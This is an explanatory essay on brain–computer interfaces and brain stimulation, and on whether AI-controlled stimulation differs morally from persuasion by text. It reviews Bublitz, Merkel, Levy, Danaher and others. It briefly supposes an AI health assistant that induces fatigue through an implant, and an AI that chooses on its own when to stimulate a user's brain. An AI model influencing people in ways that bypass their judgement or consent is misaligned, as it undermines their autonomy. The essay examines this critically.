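# Reading from the brain and writing to it: whether AI that stimulates the brain influences people differently from AI whose output they read

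## How neural interfaces read and write, and where a user can say no

A neural interface connects the nervous system to a machine. Some record the activity of nerve cells and turn it into an output, such as text on a screen, a synthetic voice or the movement of a robotic arm. Others send electricity into nerves or brain tissue to make a person hear a sound or feel a touch, to stop trembling or to lift their mood. Both kinds now use artificial intelligence. Learning algorithms translate the recordings, and algorithms have begun to control when and how strongly some devices stimulate.

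People already get advice and news from AI systems in words, which they can read, doubt and ignore. An AI connected to a brain stimulator could change what a person feels without using words. Whether that would be a new kind of influence or a more direct form of the existing kind is partly a philosophical question, but it also depends on how the devices work.

### Recording and decoding

A neuron, or nerve cell, signals by firing. Its voltage jumps and falls back within about a thousandth of a second, and this pulse travels along a fibre to other cells. An electrode is a small metal contact that picks up nearby voltage changes. Inside the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, it can detect the pulses of single neurons. On the brain's surface it records the blurred sum of many cells' activity, and on the scalp, in electroencephalography (EEG), the signal is even more blurred. *Emerging Neural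 Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a spatial resolution of 10 to 100 micrometres for electrode arrays inserted into the brain, millimetres for surface electrodes and centimetres for EEG.

The array that research groups have used most has 96 electrodes, 400 micrometres apart, which surgeons drive into the cortex with a pneumatic inserter to get close to the neurons. Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal, in *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces*, found that some of these arrays became unusable within three years, while one participant at the University of Pittsburgh was still in a trial after eight and a half. A newer device, the Stentrode, goes in through the jugular vein and records from inside a blood vessel, so surgeons don't have to open the skull.

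A read-out interface records voltages from the brain and uses a decoder, an algorithm that maps the recorded activity to an intended word or movement. To train the decoder, researchers ask the person to try repeatedly to say a given word or move a hand, and a machine-learning program picks out which patterns go with which attempts. After that, when the person attempts a word or movement, the decoder guesses which one was intended, and a computer displays the word or moves the cursor. Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* describes much the same set-up as common to all brain–computer interfaces, whether the implant has about 100 electrodes or the 1,024 in the chip from Elon Musk's company Neuralink.

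Speech implants can work very well. Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026), in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, describe a person with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Over more than eight months, the person's implant decoded attempted speech with 97.5% of words correct, from a vocabulary of 125,000. They warn, however, that much of the evidence in this field comes from single people or very small groups. Current speech implants send nothing back into the brain. The decoded words appear on a screen or play through a loudspeaker, and the user reads or hears them like anyone else in the room.

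### Stimulating

Much the same hardware can read from the brain or write to it, depending on whether the electronics record signals through an electrode or send current out through it. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues describe how researchers at the University Medical Center in Utrecht recorded from the surface of the brain using a lead made for stimulating the spinal cord, paired with an amplifier and transmitter sold for deep brain stimulation.

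In a write-in interface, a person or a program first chooses which contacts to use, how much current to send, how many pulses to deliver each second and for how long. The stimulator then delivers that pattern. Neurons near the contacts fire, or stop firing in a rhythm they were stuck in, and the change spreads to the cells they connect to. The user may then experience a percept (a conscious sensation), a movement or a shift in mood, or may notice nothing.

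A cochlear implant turns sound into pulses that stimulate the auditory nerve directly, bypassing the damaged parts of the ear. Hearing this way differs from ordinary hearing and takes time to learn, according to NIDCD, the US government's institute for research on deafness. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons place electrodes in structures far below the cortex and connect them to an implanted pulse generator. Conventional DBS delivers the same pulses all day, whatever the patient's condition, while newer adaptive systems adjust them to recorded brain activity. For Parkinson's disease, the usual targets are the subthalamic nucleus and the globus pallidus internus, two small clusters of cells in the circuits that control movement. Doctors also use DBS for tremor, epilepsy and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and researchers are testing it for depression, so some brain stimulation is already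 intended to change thoughts and feelings.

Intracortical microstimulation is a finer method that passes small currents through electrodes inside the cortex. In the area that handles touch, these currents can make a person feel contact on the skin when nothing is there. Other groups are now testing visual implants that evoke points of light. Writing doesn't always need surgery either, since magnetic pulses and weak currents applied from outside the head also alter brain activity, although Xu and colleagues consider the evidence of consistent clinical benefit limited.

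Some devices both read and write. Mavrych and colleagues describe a "digital bridge" that decodes signals from the motor cortex and stimulates the spinal cord below the injury. A man with long-standing paralysis of all four limbs used it to stand, walk and climb stairs.

### Who has which

Most devices called brain–computer interfaces, including Neuralink's implant, record brain activity. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 article on the ethics of these interfaces, defines them as devices that measure brain activity and convert it into computer output. Devices that write to the brain mostly go by other names, and far more people have them than have brain–computer interfaces. Doctors have been fitting them for decades, though news about Neuralink can leave the impression that they are just arriving.

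Nobody keeps a full register, so the figures come from different sources and cover slightly different things. For brain–computer interfaces, Patrick-Krueger and colleagues found that 67 people worldwide had received an implant in a trial between 1998 and the end of 2023, and 31 of them were still taking part. The number has grown quickly since then. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Neuralink reported in November 2026 that it had had more than 30 participants to date. It also reported that US regulators had given it permission to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support a request for approval.

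China has gone further. 澎湃新闻's *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026), whose title calls this the first year of clinical use in China, quotes a figure from Hong Bo, chief scientist at the Lingang Laboratory. He said that month that about 120 people in China had kept a brain–computer interface in place for over a month. Chinese regulators approved an implant from the company Neuracle in March 2026, the first approval of an invasive brain–computer interface anywhere, and doctors had since written 12 commercial prescriptions for it. The three counts add up to a little over 200. That total misses other companies' recent trials and includes a few people who also receive stimulation for touch, but "a few hundred" is probably about right.

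NIDCD reported roughly 736,900 registered cochlear implants by December 2019. The number of people may be lower, because some have one in each ear. *Equitable access to cochlear implants* cites an estimate of one million recipients by 2021–2022. For DBS, BCI Intel, a tracking website of uncertain reliability, gives more than 200,000 people, plus over 8,000 with a NeuroPace device that detects seizure activity and stimulates in response. Even if the DBS figure is twice the true one, people with DBS outnumber people with an implanted reader by several hundred to one. For cochlear implants, the ratio is in the thousands.

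### "Take a break", by two routes

Suppose an AI health assistant has the job of getting a tired user to rest. It is eleven at night and she is still working. The assistant can put the words "take a break" on her screen. Or, if she had a suitable implant (this one is imaginary), it could stimulate her brain so that she feels fatigued. The two chains of causes look like this:

- By text: AI output → screen → eyes → understanding → judgement → belief
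- By stimulation: AI output → stimulator → neural activity → changed state

A person can reject an influence at four points: before delivery, on noticing its source, on judging its content, and afterwards by undoing it. These points of refusal differ between the two chains.

A person can easily refuse an AI's text before reading it by muting the app, closing the laptop or never installing the software. With a brain stimulator, she can decline the surgery, set limits in advance on what the software may do, or switch the device off. But she can't refuse one pulse and accept the next, as she could by looking away from a message, unless the device requires her approval first. If the stimulator also controls a tremor, switching it off ends that treatment along with the influence.

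A user can also more easily tell when text comes from an AI. An app's words appear in a box with the app's name on it, while fatigue caused by a stimulator late in the evening feels like the ordinary tiredness she would expect at that hour. This difference depends partly on design, since a chatbot can pose as a friend and a manufacturer could build a stimulator that shows a light whenever it is active.

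The chains differ most at the point where she judges the content. When she reads "Take a break," she can consider whether she is really tired, whether the work can wait and whether the app knows anything about either before she believes or does anything. The earlier links are less voluntary than they look, since a literate adult who glances at three short words understands them before deciding whether to. On the stimulation chain, she has no chance to judge the content between the pulse and the feeling. She can still think about the feeling afterward. She might remember that she slept nine hours last night, suspect the device and carry on working. But by then she already feels tired and has to decide what to do about it in that state.

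If the fatigue fades when the current stops, she can undo this effect faster than most people can get rid of a belief. But Mavrych and colleagues note that in dystonia, a disorder of muscle tone and posture, the benefit of DBS builds up over weeks to months, so it would be rash to assume that every effect of stimulation disappears as soon as the current stops. Undoing an influence also usually depends on the earlier points, because she is unlikely to reverse one that she never noticed.

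Suppose the user is deaf and has a cochlear implant, and the assistant speaks its message aloud. The implant stimulates her auditory nerve, which counts as writing, but she hears a sentence that she can understand, weigh, and accept or reject, just as in the text chain. The short chain above therefore applies to stimulation that delivers a feeling or an urge, while stimulation that delivers a message can include all the later steps.

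### Three questions that run together

Influence is any effect that one party's action has on what another person believes, feels, wants or does. Persuasion is influence through considerations that the person can understand, weigh and reject. Manipulation is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgement, usually in a way they would object to if they saw it happening. Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins, but even on this rough definition, the line between manipulation and other influence doesn't match the line between stimulation and text. If the assistant writes, falsely, that all her colleagues have gone to bed, it manipulates her through text alone. If she asks her doctor to set the stimulator to make her sleepy at eleven, the pulses influence her without persuasion or manipulation.

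It is easy to confuse three questions: whether the two routes differ physically, whether they differ in how well people can resist them, and whether they differ morally. They plainly differ physically, but that doesn't settle the other two questions. A stimulator that requires permission before every session may be easier to resist than an app that sends notifications all day. How easily someone can resist an influence also doesn't determine whether it wrongs them. The lie about her colleagues wrongs her even though she can easily check it, while the sleepiness she ordered for herself may be impossible to fight off and wrongs nobody.

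In *BCI, Personal Identity and Autonomy. Ulysses on the Ship of Theseus*, Morente Parra builds on a distinction between read-out and write-in devices that she takes from Xiao-Yu Sun and Ye Bin. She argues that reading mainly threatens privacy and mental integrity, whereas writing directly affects a person's agency and continuity over time, because it may alter decisions or induce responses without the person's full control. She thus goes from the fact that a device writes to the brain to a claim about how well the person can resist it, and that claim needs its own evidence for each device. She also describes the brain under deep brain stimulation (DBS) as passive and the device as active. This is a fair account of the wiring, but a man whose tremor stops under stimulation can hold a cup again, and it would be odd to say that he has less control over his life than before.

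There are four main positions on whether writing to the brain is morally different from influencing someone through what they read. The first is that it is different, because it changes a mental state without engaging the person's capacity to perceive, weigh and judge, which philosophers call bypassing. The second is the philosopher Neil Levy's parity principle, which holds that the means of changing a mind is morally irrelevant in itself and that only the effect on the person matters. The third is that the difference depends on sensitivity to reasons, meaning whether the process that changed the person's mind would have had a different result if the reasons had been different, regardless of whether it used words or electrical stimulation. The fourth and most practical is that what matters is whether the user can see the influence, resist it and withdraw from it, so a stimulator that allows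 all three could be better than a screen that doesn't.

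## The first position: writing into the brain is a different kind of influence

Two legal scholars, Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, gave this position its best-known form in "Crimes Against Minds" (2014). If a man secretly gives a colleague a drug that makes her more trusting, the law treats this as an offence against her body, even though he only wanted to affect her mind. The philosopher Thomas Douglas reports in *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation* that Bublitz and Merkel find this puzzling, since the effects that matter most are mental. To address this, they propose a right to mental self-determination. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right*, by Douglas and Forsberg (2021), quotes them as saying that this right includes "freedom from mental manipulations" and from severe interference by the state or other people.

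Their argument for treating brain stimulation as a special threat to this right runs roughly as follows:

1. An indirect influence, such as speech or a picture, reaches a person through her outward senses, and her own psychological processes work on it before it changes what she thinks, feels or wants.
2. Those processes give her some control, because she can notice the influence, question it and resist it.
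3. A direct influence, such as a drug or an electric current, reaches the brain by another route and bypasses those processes.
4. So she has less control over a mental state that someone produces directly.
5. A state over which she had less control expresses her less.
6. People have a right to determine their own mental states, so changing them directly without consent is normally wrong, while changing them indirectly is normally allowed.

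The tired user, for instance, could question the words "take a break" before acting on them, but she would feel the stimulated fatigue before she could question it. *The Right to Mental Integrity* (Cassinadri, 2025) lists the abilities at stake as detecting, filtering, engaging with and counteracting an influence.

Bublitz and Merkel's claim about expression doesn't require a theory of the true self, because they leave each person to decide what her authentic personality is. They object only to other people deciding it for her. Mendlow (2018) uses a similar right, against the direct and forcible manipulation of minds, to help explain why the state may not punish people for their thoughts.

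### What "direct" means

In *Moral Enhancement*, Focquaert and Schermer (2015) distinguished direct from indirect interventions by what they aim to change. On their definitions, an indirect intervention such as talk therapy aims to change thought and behaviour and thereby rewires the brain, whereas a direct one such as DBS aims to change the brain and thereby changes thought and behaviour. Bublitz objected that nobody can change a mind without changing a brain, since conversation also alters neural activity. Focquaert and Schermer accepted the point and explained that they had meant the process by which a change comes about.

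The length of the causal chain doesn't separate direct from indirect influence either. Bublitz compares a person watching psychedelic patterns on a large screen with a person who swallows a drug that produces the same patterns. Light from the screen reaches the retina and activates the visual system almost at once, while the drug has to pass through the digestive system, the bloodstream and the blood-brain barrier. By that measure, the screen is more direct than the drug.

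So he settled for a technical definition. An intervention is indirect if the person perceives it through her outward senses and direct otherwise, with no degrees in between. This definition is clear enough to apply, but the distinction has no obvious moral importance, since it is hard to see why eyes and ears should matter in themselves. Any importance has to come from the control people have over what they see and hear.

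### Effort and control

Focquaert and Schermer looked instead at whether the person takes part in the change. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a patient makes a continued effort to practise new ways of thinking and acting, and she can keep some changes and drop others as she goes. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) takes effect without her doing anything. They think her reflection is more likely to suffer under DBS, because the changes are abrupt or because she doesn't notice them happening, though they don't claim she is unable to reflect. They think drugs usually leave more room for reflection than DBS but less than therapy.

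Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, broadly agree, but they also describe how a passive patient could gain autonomy. DBS for anorexia might work by creating a desire for food, by strengthening control over the compulsion to lose weight, or by improving mood. A patient who wants to be rid of the compulsion, and who can resist it during stimulation, directs her own life more than before, even though she made no effort to bring about the change.

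Bublitz also gives counterexamples. In one, a state organises nationwide screenings of a film about refugees, and many viewers change their opinions on immigration just by sitting and watching. Someone who takes LSD, by contrast, may spend hours examining her altered thoughts. She does more mental work than the viewers, even though the drug is a direct influence and the film an indirect one. The results of therapy are not always easier to reject either, since nobody can undo the effects of a course of psychotherapy, while a DBS patient can have the voltage turned down in minutes.

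He concludes that activity matters mainly as a rough sign of control, and that people can keep control even when an intervention acts directly on the brain. A patient who sets the parameters of her own stimulator keeps her autonomy, even though the effects then occur automatically. Her autonomy is threatened when other people control the stimulator without her consent. Focquaert and Schermer agreed that control matters morally, so long as it includes voluntariness and the person's endorsement of any change in her identity, both before and after it happens.

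This is a large concession for anyone who thinks writing to the brain is objectionable in itself, because it makes the objection depend on who operates the electrode. It also makes stimulation by an AI look more worrying than a device the patient adjusts herself, since a patient whose stimulator sets its own output has given up at least some control.

### Reading, writing and consent

Morente Parra applies this position to neural interfaces. Drawing on a 2023 article by Xiao-Yu Sun and Ye Bin, she claims that reading mainly threatens privacy while writing threatens agency. She also worries about consent. If stimulation changes a user's personality, it is unclear whether to follow the wishes of the person who signed the consent form or those of the person who now wants the device left on. She illustrates this with Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens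 without steering towards them. The crew do well to follow his earlier order over whatever he shouts later. In her version, however, the mast belongs to the Ship of Theseus, which changed so much that people could hardly recognise it. A device that only records doesn't create this problem, at least not by altering the brain.

The division between privacy and agency isn't entirely clean, though. Cassinadri describes several attacks on a DBS device. In one, a hacker who knows nothing about the patient damages brain tissue by overstimulating it, without invading anyone's privacy. In another, a hacker steals data about the patient's chronic pain and uses it to stimulate the brain in a way that causes more pain. Reading alone can also affect agency, because someone who believed that others were monitoring her thoughts all day would probably start to censor them.

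### The green corridor

The main objection to this position is that many ordinary influences reach people through their senses and still bypass their judgement. Music can make a shopper linger, and an advertisement can make people feel warmly about a make of car. A child bitten by a dog may still fear dogs decades after learning that most are harmless.

Hunger is a difficult case for a different reason. It arises inside the body, through hormones and nerves, and can affect a decision. A negotiator who withholds lunch until the other side signs is using their hunger to influence them, but it is hard to say whether that influence works through their outward senses or bypasses those senses.

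Douglas makes the objection precise with two imaginary prisons. In one, the superintendent announces that she will reduce aggressive impulses by releasing a drug into the corridors as a visible but scentless spray. In the other, the superintendent announces that she will paint the corridors a soothing green, which has the same effect through some subconscious mechanism. Douglas stipulates that neither method has side effects, that the effects last equally long, and that both would be about equally burdensome for prisoners to avoid, whether by wearing a gas mask all day or by keeping their eyes closed.

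The prisoners can see both the spray and the paint. They can't look at a green wall and decide not to see green, and they have no more insight into how the colour calms them than into how the drug does. If the spray is objectionable because it bypasses judgement, then the paint should be objectionable too, yet many people would object only to the spray. Douglas made up the paint's calming effect, so the case is no evidence about real prisons, but it separates the route of influence from everything else that usually goes with it.

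Bublitz answers that perception still gives people some protection. He grants that they have more control over sights and sounds that reach awareness than over those that don't. But he suggests that even below awareness, the whole system has more control over the kinds of stimuli it evolved to process than over electricity, magnetic fields or chemicals. He acknowledges that this depends on empirical assumptions and may have exceptions. His guess is plausible for sights and sounds in general, but much less so for those designed to evade this control. Evolved responses can be exploited, as food companies have easily done with people's liking for sugar.

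Bublitz and Merkel also reply that the influencer's interests matter. People may paint their houses and design their shops as they wish, even to affect visitors, because the law protects their interest in doing so. Someone who secretly sprays oxytocin, a hormone linked with trust, or holds a magnetic coil over another person's head normally has no such protected interest.

Douglas thinks this reply fails whichever reason is given for saying that the superintendent has no business altering the prisoners' brain chemistry. If the reason is that their brain chemistry is part of their bodies, the complaint is about interference with bodies, but Bublitz and Merkel wanted to explain what is wrong with interference with minds. If the reason is how the spray changes their minds, defenders still have to explain what is wrong with changing minds in that way, and once they have done so, they no longer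 need the point about whose business it is.

That seems right morally, but it weakens the legal version of the position less. In a later chapter, *Why Means Matter*, Bublitz says his dualism is normative and doesn't claim that mind and brain are separate things. In his view, the law should prohibit nonconsensual direct interventions, with few exceptions, and permit indirect ones by default, especially when they count as free speech. Such a rule could be worth having even if the route of influence is only a rough guide to loss of control, just as a speed limit is worth having even though some people drive safely above it. Bublitz also argues that direct interventions misappropriate the brain's mechanisms, and he answers objections from Levy, who defends the parity principle. Douglas has since drawn his own line based on whether a process is sensitive to reasons, according to the Uehiro Oxford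 Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026).

### Two narrower versions

Much of the recent debate concerns a right to mental integrity, the mental counterpart of the right against bodily interference. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel object that this right would demand too much, since people have no general duty to leave one another's minds alone. Aas replies to them in defence of the right. Two proposals try to answer their objection by adding conditions.

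Zohny and colleagues (2023) don't think it matters whether an influence passes through the sense organs. They discuss an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which two players told a third when to rotate a falling block in a game like Tetris. The third player received the message as stimulation of the visual part of her brain, which she experienced as a flash of light. Some signals were deliberately false, so she had to judge whether to trust each flash, as she would if the other players had spoken to her. The stimulation bypassed her eyes but didn't interfere with her reasoning.

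On their account, stimulation threatens mental integrity only if it both bypasses reasoning and reliably alienates the person from her own mental states, so that they seem separate from her, sometimes distressingly. They add the alienation condition because without it, "mental integrity" would just be another name for autonomy. Consent doesn't remove the threat. A patient with Parkinson's disease might accept stimulation knowing that some of her feelings will seem foreign to her. She might gain autonomy overall, because she can pursue things she values, but still lose some mental integrity. They acknowledge that it is controversial how far deep brain stimulation causes such alienation.

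Cassinadri finds alienation too narrow, because people can suffer serious mental harm without it. His version has three conditions:

- The influence bypasses reasoning and is significant, whether it is direct or indirect.
- The person has not given informed consent.
- It causes mental harm, meaning either suffering or the loss of some mental capacity.

He judges significance by criteria from Douglas: how many mental states the influence alters, how central they are, and how large and permanent the change is. He admits that nobody has found a clear threshold. A perfume that gives passers-by a slight emotional response falls below it, while one that made everyone fall in love with its wearer would be well above it.

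In his view, influences that meet all the conditions except harm can still be wrong, because they violate a different right, cognitive liberty, which is roughly the right to control one's own mind. In an example he takes from Douglas, one manipulator makes a man called Lucien gloomy while he dreams, and a second then relieves the gloom. Both interfere with Lucien's cognitive liberty, but only the first violates his mental integrity.

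These conditions make the right less demanding, but accepting them means giving up much of the original position. Cassinadri's version covers words and images as well as electrodes. He reports that, for Zohny and colleagues, what matters is how much control the person has, and directness is an imperfect proxy for it. Someone who accepts either version can still expect brain stimulation to bypass reasoning more often than text does, but that is a prediction about devices and could be false for any particular one.

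### A touch, a mood and a hidden image

The versions lead to different conclusions about fairly simple cases. For example, three things might happen to a woman who hasn't agreed to any of them. An implant makes her feel a light touch on her fingertip. A stimulator lifts her mood for an afternoon. A screen shows her a subliminal image, one too brief for her to see consciously, and she becomes slightly keener on a brand of tea.

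| What makes an influence objectionable | Touch | Lifted mood | Subliminal image |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't come through the outward senses | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| The person is passive | Unclear | Counts | Probably counts |
| It bypasses reasoning and reliably alienates | Doesn't count | Counts only if such moods reliably feel foreign | Probably doesn't count |
| It bypasses reasoning, without consent, and harms | Doesn't count unless it hurts | Counts only if it harms her | Doesn't count at this strength |

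Bublitz's definition works least well for the touch. The current bypasses the skin, so under this definition the touch is a direct intervention, in the same class as a drug that changes her politics. But once she feels it, she can wonder what it was, decide that the implant caused it and go back to work, much as she could after a tap from a colleague. Zohny and colleagues would leave it out for that reason. So would Cassinadri, unless the current hurt, because pain is a harm even if she understands its cause. Passivity is not a clear test in this case, because she did nothing to cause the touch, but the same is true of most taps on the shoulder.

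The definition errs in the other direction with the subliminal image. The image entered through her eyes, so it is indirect and presumptively allowed, although she can neither notice it nor question it. Bublitz can say that she has less control over it than over a visible advertisement, but he would still have to say that she has more control over it than over the touch, which seems backwards. Focquaert and Schermer were writing about therapies and brain interventions, but their worry about concealed changes applies equally to a subliminal image. The two narrower versions exclude the image because its effect is so mild. A slightly stronger liking for a tea feels like her own and does her no harm. But an image that left her anxious for weeks would meet all of Cassinadri's conditions.

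The lifted mood is closest to what people fear from a device that writes to the brain, and it is wrong by both the definition by the senses and the test of passivity. The current gives her no reasons to examine, and the good mood may affect how she later thinks about it. The narrower versions are less decisive. If the stimulation leaves people feeling like themselves on a good day, it causes no alienation, and Zohny and colleagues would have to describe the wrong as a loss of autonomy that leaves her mental integrity intact. On Cassinadri's version, she is like Lucien after his gloom lifts. Someone has violated her cognitive liberty but has not harmed her, as long as her judgement still works normally. This conclusion is uncomfortable for anyone worried about manipulation, because a skilled manipulator would aim for a change that she enjoys and takes to be her own.

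## The second position: the route does not matter in itself

Neil Levy introduced the parity principle in his 2007 book *Neuroethics*. He was answering people who thought that drugs and brain stimulation change minds in a fundamentally different way from conversation, schooling or taking notes. Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, quotes Levy's two versions of the principle. In the strong version, the mind extends into the outside world, so altering the things a person thinks with is morally on a par with altering her brain, other things being equal. In the weak version, the two are on a par only to the extent that objections to one also apply to the other.

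The strong version rests on the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998. In their example, Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has a poor memory, looks it up in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does the same job as Inga's neurons. The weak version needs only the claim that thinking depends on things outside the head, just as most people need pen and paper for long multiplication.

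Levy, who accepts the extended mind thesis, argues in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* (2007) that if it is true, interventions in the brain can't be especially problematic just because they are internal. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) works out what else would follow, without endorsing the thesis. Tearing the museum's address out of Otto's notebook could violate his mental integrity, just as rearranging Inga's memories would violate hers. A brain device could also become part of its user's mind, so tampering with it would interfere with her mind as well as her property.

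### Calming someone in two ways

Suppose a resident of a care home becomes agitated every evening. In one version, a doctor adjusts a brain stimulator she already has, and she grows calm. In the other, the staff move her from a room above the kitchen to a quiet one facing the garden, and she grows equally calm. Neither change has side effects, and she can think as clearly as before.

Many people would be more uneasy about the stimulator. To apply the weak principle, they would list their reasons and check whether each one also applies to the change of room. If they object that nobody asked her about the stimulator, it also matters whether anybody asked her about the room. If they object that a calm resident is less likely to complain about bad food, the home gains that advantage from the change of room too. If she had needed surgery to receive the stimulator, the danger of the operation would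 still count against it, because changing her room involves no surgery. Heinrichs stresses that Levy never treats such risks as irrelevant. But if the only remaining difference is that the stimulator puts electricity into her brain, then on Levy's view they have no reason to object to it more than to the change of room.

The comparison can make people less worried about the stimulator or more worried about the room. The legal scholar John Danaher describes both possibilities in *The Extended Mind, Ethical Parity and the Replaceability Criterion* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018).

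The weak version can't refute the first position on its own, though. Someone who agrees with Bublitz and Merkel could accept it and reply that bypassing her judgement is a reason against the pulses that doesn't apply to the room. Levy therefore has to show that bypassing doesn't distinguish the two cases in the way they think it does.

### Levy's answer to Bublitz and Merkel

Levy (2016), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, stated the principle more strongly than either earlier version, holding that only the effect on the person counts and the means do not count at all. Bublitz and Merkel had claimed that direct interventions leave people with less control. Levy replied that an influence that passes through a person's psychology can destroy just as much control and leave her with mental states that reflect her just as little. He also argued that some direct interventions are morally unproblematic.

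The point about control is a good one. But a swindler might court a lonely man by email for months. He reads every message carefully, raises his doubts, accepts her explanations and finally sends her his savings. His own psychological processes work on the influence at every stage, and the swindler relies on them. Bublitz and Merkel can say that he at least has a chance to detect the fraud, which he wouldn't have with a pulse of brain stimulation. That is true, but then the size of the chance matters, and it varies between frauds and between devices.

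Levy's last argument is that indirect influences threaten people's autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct ones, and will for the foreseeable future, so the distinction isn't useful even as a rule of thumb. This is less convincing. A rule of thumb should indicate how suspicious to be of a particular influence given its route, which can't be judged from the total damage each route does. Almost everyone sees advertisements all day, while very few people have a deep brain stimulator, so words and images could easily do more damage in total even if each one were much less dangerous.

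*Parity principle*, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's summary of the seminar, reports that Levy compares modifications with the same function and finds few problems unique to enhancement. This comparison works well for the calm resident, because a quiet room can have the same effect as the stimulator. It is harder to apply when no ordinary influence has the same effect as the device, as when an implant gives a paralysed man a feeling of touch in his hand.

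### Notebooks, brains and fly balls

DeMarco and Ford (2014), in *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle*, reject the strong version and argue against resting it on the extended mind thesis. They accept that the mind depends on outside props, but amend the weak version. They compare an alteration of an outside prop only with a "functionally similar" alteration of the brain, and they consider reasons for accepting an alteration as well as for objecting to it. A 2015 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives their wording.

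In practice, this means first deciding whether it is acceptable to alter a mental function, such as mood or memory, for a given reason. If it is wrong to calm the resident just to give the night staff an easier shift, it is wrong by either method. If it is acceptable because she hates being agitated, the choice of method still depends on how well each one works, its side effects and its social consequences, and the room may be the better option.

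The same essay lists three differences between memory in the brain and memory in a notebook or phone. First, memories in the brain change when recalled and affect what a person perceives and wants, whereas Otto's notebook entries stay as he wrote them. Second, Otto's notebook can be replaced, unlike the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form long-term memories. Third, internal memories shape conscious experience more deeply. The essay acknowledges that technology could narrow some of these gaps.

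Heinrichs finds a more basic fault in the strong version. To get from the extended mind to moral parity, Levy needs an unstated premise, that everything contributing to a mind has equal moral value. Heinrichs tests this premise with the example of a baseball outfielder, who catches a fly ball by running so that it seems to him to move in a straight line, which saves him from calculating its path. The moving ball therefore contributes to his thinking. But interfering with the ball only breaks the rules of the game, while interfering with the player's visual cortex is probably criminal assault.

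Heinrichs thinks that a tool has moral value only because of the person who uses it, though that value can be very high. He imagines a hearing implant, fitted early in life, that nobody could replace later. Damaging it would harm its owner as much as damaging a natural cochlea. So he gives great weight to whether a tool can be replaced. Danaher worries that if people could one day easily replace parts of their brains, this view might make destroying one seem almost trivial. He would accept that it was less wrong than it is now, but not that it was fine.

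Heinrichs also doubts that brain stimulators fit theories of situated cognition, a family of views that thinking depends on or includes the body and its surroundings. He assesses transcranial devices, which stimulate the brain from outside the head, against eight criteria from the philosopher Richard Heersmink. Three of the criteria, including trust, suit tools that carry information, and he argues that these stimulators carry none. The devices do badly on the other five. Their effects are small and unreliable, people use them only occasionally, and the magnetic kind is bulky and needs careful aiming. He considers deep brain stimulation a much better candidate, although it may affect movement more than thinking. Implants that produce sensations of touch or points of light would do better still on the information criteria, because they can carry a signal about the world.

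This last objection weakens Levy's position less than the baseball example does. His argument doesn't require the stimulator to be part of the patient's mind, because a device can change a mind without being part of it. Even the baseball example leaves his 2016 principle largely intact, because the example compares interfering with a ball to interfering with a brain. Someone who reads "take a break" and someone who receives a pulse both end up with a changed brain, and the question is whether it matters how the change happened. Heinrichs himself accepts weak parity. He thinks the same moral reasons can apply to an influence wherever it acts, although people also have a claim to bodily integrity that protects their brains but not their notebooks.

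### Danaher's case for changing the brain

Critics who point out differences between the brain and outside tools usually conclude that people should be more cautious about altering the brain. Danaher's *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement* accepts that the two probably differ in practice but draws the opposite conclusion. It compares internal means of improving moral behaviour, such as drugs and implants, with external ones, mainly apps and devices run by algorithms, and assumes that both work.

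A drug that heightened a legislator's empathy before a vote on a social justice bill might help her notice moral issues she had missed, and she might go on noticing them later. An app that recommended a vote and rewarded her for following the recommendation could lead her to vote the same way without understanding the reasons for it. Danaher expects people to become complacent about such advice and gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves. He also expects the algorithms to be too opaque for most people to check. He considers this politically dangerous because he thinks the legitimacy of public decisions depends partly on whether people can understand them and take part in them.

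He admits that a book also influences people from outside and can improve their reasoning by giving them arguments. He would not object to a digital assistant that did the same, but he thought such assistants unlikely, because much of the appeal of digital assistants is that they save people from having to think. AI systems now explain their advice at length when asked, which weakens this part of his argument. His worry about complacency is still reasonable, since users can skip the explanation.

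Danaher's hopes for internal enhancement are also speculative, and one thought experiment seriously challenges them. Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagine a God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and secretly changes the mind of anyone about to commit murder. It acts on the brain, so it is an internal means, but Danaher doesn't want to defend it. He replies that control over an internal enhancement should stay with the person or close to her, for example through a switch she can flip. An AI that chose on its own when to stimulate a user's brain would be much closer to the God Machine than to the switch. Bublitz, who is far more suspicious of brain interventions, made much the same concession about patients who set their own stimulators.

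*Internal and External Moral Enhancements*, a later article on the dispute, describes Danaher as arguing that Levy's principle is invalid. Danaher does say that the differences undermine the principle's overall credibility, but he agrees with the weak version and uses it in his own argument. He objects to apps because they bypass conscious reasoning, which is the same reason other people object to implants.

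### Buller on rational autonomy

In *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis*, Buller (2025) links the alarm about devices that alter the brain to the assumption that direct brain interventions uniquely undermine a person's rational autonomy, while other forms of persuasion and manipulation depend on it to succeed. Anyone who believes this may find the extended mind thesis frightening, since it seems to place parts of the mind in objects on desks and in pockets, where other people can get at them.

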